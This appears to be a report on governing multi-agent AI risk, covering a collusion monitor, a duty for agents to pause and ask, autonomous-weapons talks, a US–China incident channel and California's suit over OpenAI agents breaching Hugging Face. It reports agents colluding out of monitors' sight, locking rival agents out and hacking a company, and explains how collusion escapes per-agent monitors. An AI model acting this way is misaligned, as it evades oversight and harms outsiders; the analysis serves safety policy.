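Whether a safety instruction is worth the honest requests it makes an agent refuse depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. As an invented example, suppose an instruction makes an agent resist 10 more of every 100 malicious messages but refuse 30 more of every 100 honest requests, and one message in a thousand is malicious. The instruction is then worth using only if a successful attack does at least about 3,000 times as much harm as a refused honest request. That may well be true for agents that move a bank's money, but not for agents that draft newsletters.

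The paper dates from early 2025, and current models may behave differently with either defence. A vaccine based on known attacks might also do little against a new attack.

### Watching the whole group

A monitor that checks agents one at a time can miss collusion, because each agent's behaviour may look normal. Lazer and colleagues describe GUARDIAN, a system that represents agents' interactions as a graph that changes over time. It flags patterns that suggest collusion or escalation.

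OpenAI's accidental message board shows why such a monitor could help. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about one per agent every eight minutes. A single agent writing to a software server at that rate might not attract attention. But anyone who compared the agents would have seen 53 supposedly isolated programs reading and writing the same files.

False alarms are a serious problem because there are so many possible connections. The 1,200 agents that eventually used the board form 719,400 pairs, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000 would raise about 72 false alarms. Honest teamwork also looks a lot like collusion, just as genuine campaigners can look like a bot network.

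Such a monitor would miss collusion that involves no messages. The agents that matched each other's prices by reading a public list never messaged each other, so a graph of their conversations would be empty, and a regulator would have to study the prices instead. When the agents belong to competing companies, nobody sees all the traffic, and the companies have legitimate reasons to keep it private.

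### Stopping to ask

If two agents have conflicting instructions, the people who gave them have to decide which should take priority. An agent with a duty to stop and ask would pause when something keeps undoing its work, leave a note for the other agent and alert its owner. Many of the truces between Anthropic's agents ended with a request for a person to step in, so current models can do this. But some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out first, so the duty would have to apply before an agent takes that step.

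Human oversight takes staff time. If a company has 1,000 agents and each asks one question a day that takes five minutes to answer, staff will spend 83 hours a day answering them, a full working day for about ten people. Staff who approve requests all day are also likely to stop reading them carefully.

A bigger problem is that agents gain an advantage by ignoring the duty. If one of three agents stops to ask and the other two carry on, they install their versions while it waits. A hostile agent could provoke conflicts to keep its rivals waiting. A company can prevent this among its own agents by imposing the duty on all of them. Rival companies need a law or a contract to do the same, and armies need an agreement between governments.

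### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed such an agreement for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once a person activates them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so governments disagree about whether they need their own rules and whether those rules should be binding.

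The treaty's members review it every five years, and they met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to turn those elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

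UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

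About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a few opponents were enough to block the rules. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

Even a strong treaty might do little about clashes between machines. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could reduce the risk of a flash war. But an interceptor drone that attacks only other drones might fall outside both bans. If an operator picks the target with a click, as in Ukraine's June trial, the drone may not count as autonomous.

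Human control is also hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's click to attack today could attack without one after a software update, and its wreckage might not show which version it was running. A News notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

Some observers and former military officials think that states should be ready to negotiate outside the UN framework. This worked for supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines, who left the same convention's process and signed their own treaty in 1997 without the US, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable and harder to buy, but it would not limit how two armies' machines reacted to each other if one army had not signed. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a binding protocol, according to the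 Ukrainian news site LB.ua, while Russia obstructed the talks.

### Rules for encounters

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and the Soviet Union was more modest. It regulated how crews behaved near each other but did not limit either side's weapons. The two countries' warships and aircraft had been shadowing each other closely, and some ships had collided. Under the agreement, commanders had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal what they were doing, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on this one.

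Two countries might, for example, program their patrol drones to keep a minimum distance, signal that no person is steering them, and limit the size of any automatic response. The last rule would directly limit a reaction loop. If each side responds with at most 90% of the number of drones it faced, a clash that starts with 10 drones shrinks with each response, and the total never exceeds 100 drones, however long the clash lasts.

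One side could keep a clash from growing without the other's help. If it always sent half as many drones as it faced, while its opponent kept sending 30% more than it faced, the number of drones sent would fall by 35% with each full round. But it would be outnumbered two to one each time it responded, which is why a commander would want the other side to promise restraint first.

That promise is difficult to check. In 1972 a captain could see whether the other ship's guns were pointing at him, but nobody can see a response limit in a drone's software until the drone responds. Opponents can also abuse a known rule, because they can safely take the first shot at a drone that never fires first. The agreement would therefore suit surveillance drones in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid a fight and can accept losing a machine, but it would be of little use to Russia and Ukraine.

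### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US calls AI "super intelligence". On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

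Such a channel is meant to help a government tell an accident from an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission might trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to be for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

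An attacker can also claim that an attack was an accident, so an alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the other side admits every accident but also passes off half of its attacks as accidents, its message raises the odds of an accident to only 2 to 1. An attacker would seldom want to alert a victim who had noticed nothing. If attackers would do so one time in 20, an early alert raises the odds to 20 to 1.

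Early warnings require companies to know what their agents are doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. A hotline would have carried no warning in that time. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

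Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Treasury secretary describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording may not cover the minor clash that would start a flash war.

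### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability for the harm their agents do to outsiders gives companies a financial reason to install breakers and limit permissions before running those agents. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

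California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the court to decide what the agents intended. The state wants a court order to change the company's practices, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the case.

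The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Eighty violations would cost $400,000. If the court counted each of the 700 agents in the July attack, the total would be $3.5 million, and if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions, $88 million. Unless the court finds a very large number of violations, the order to change practices matters more than the fines.

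IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The biggest problem with using lawsuits as a safeguard is that they may discourage such reports. OpenAI's admission is now part of the case against it, so other companies may investigate less or write less down, which would leave fewer incidents to share through a US–China channel. California could answer that voluntary disclosure was already failing, since it alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. A law that required companies to report incidents, and punished concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, would remove much of the conflict between suing companies and encouraging them to disclose.

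Lawsuits also reach only defendants that a court can identify and compel. California can sue a company in San Francisco, but not a foreign army or the unknown operator of a criminal's AI agent. The Hugging Face case is simpler than many future ones may be, because every agent in the attack belonged to OpenAI. If agents from two companies had met on the message board and planned the break-in together, each company could have argued that its own agents would have done nothing alone.
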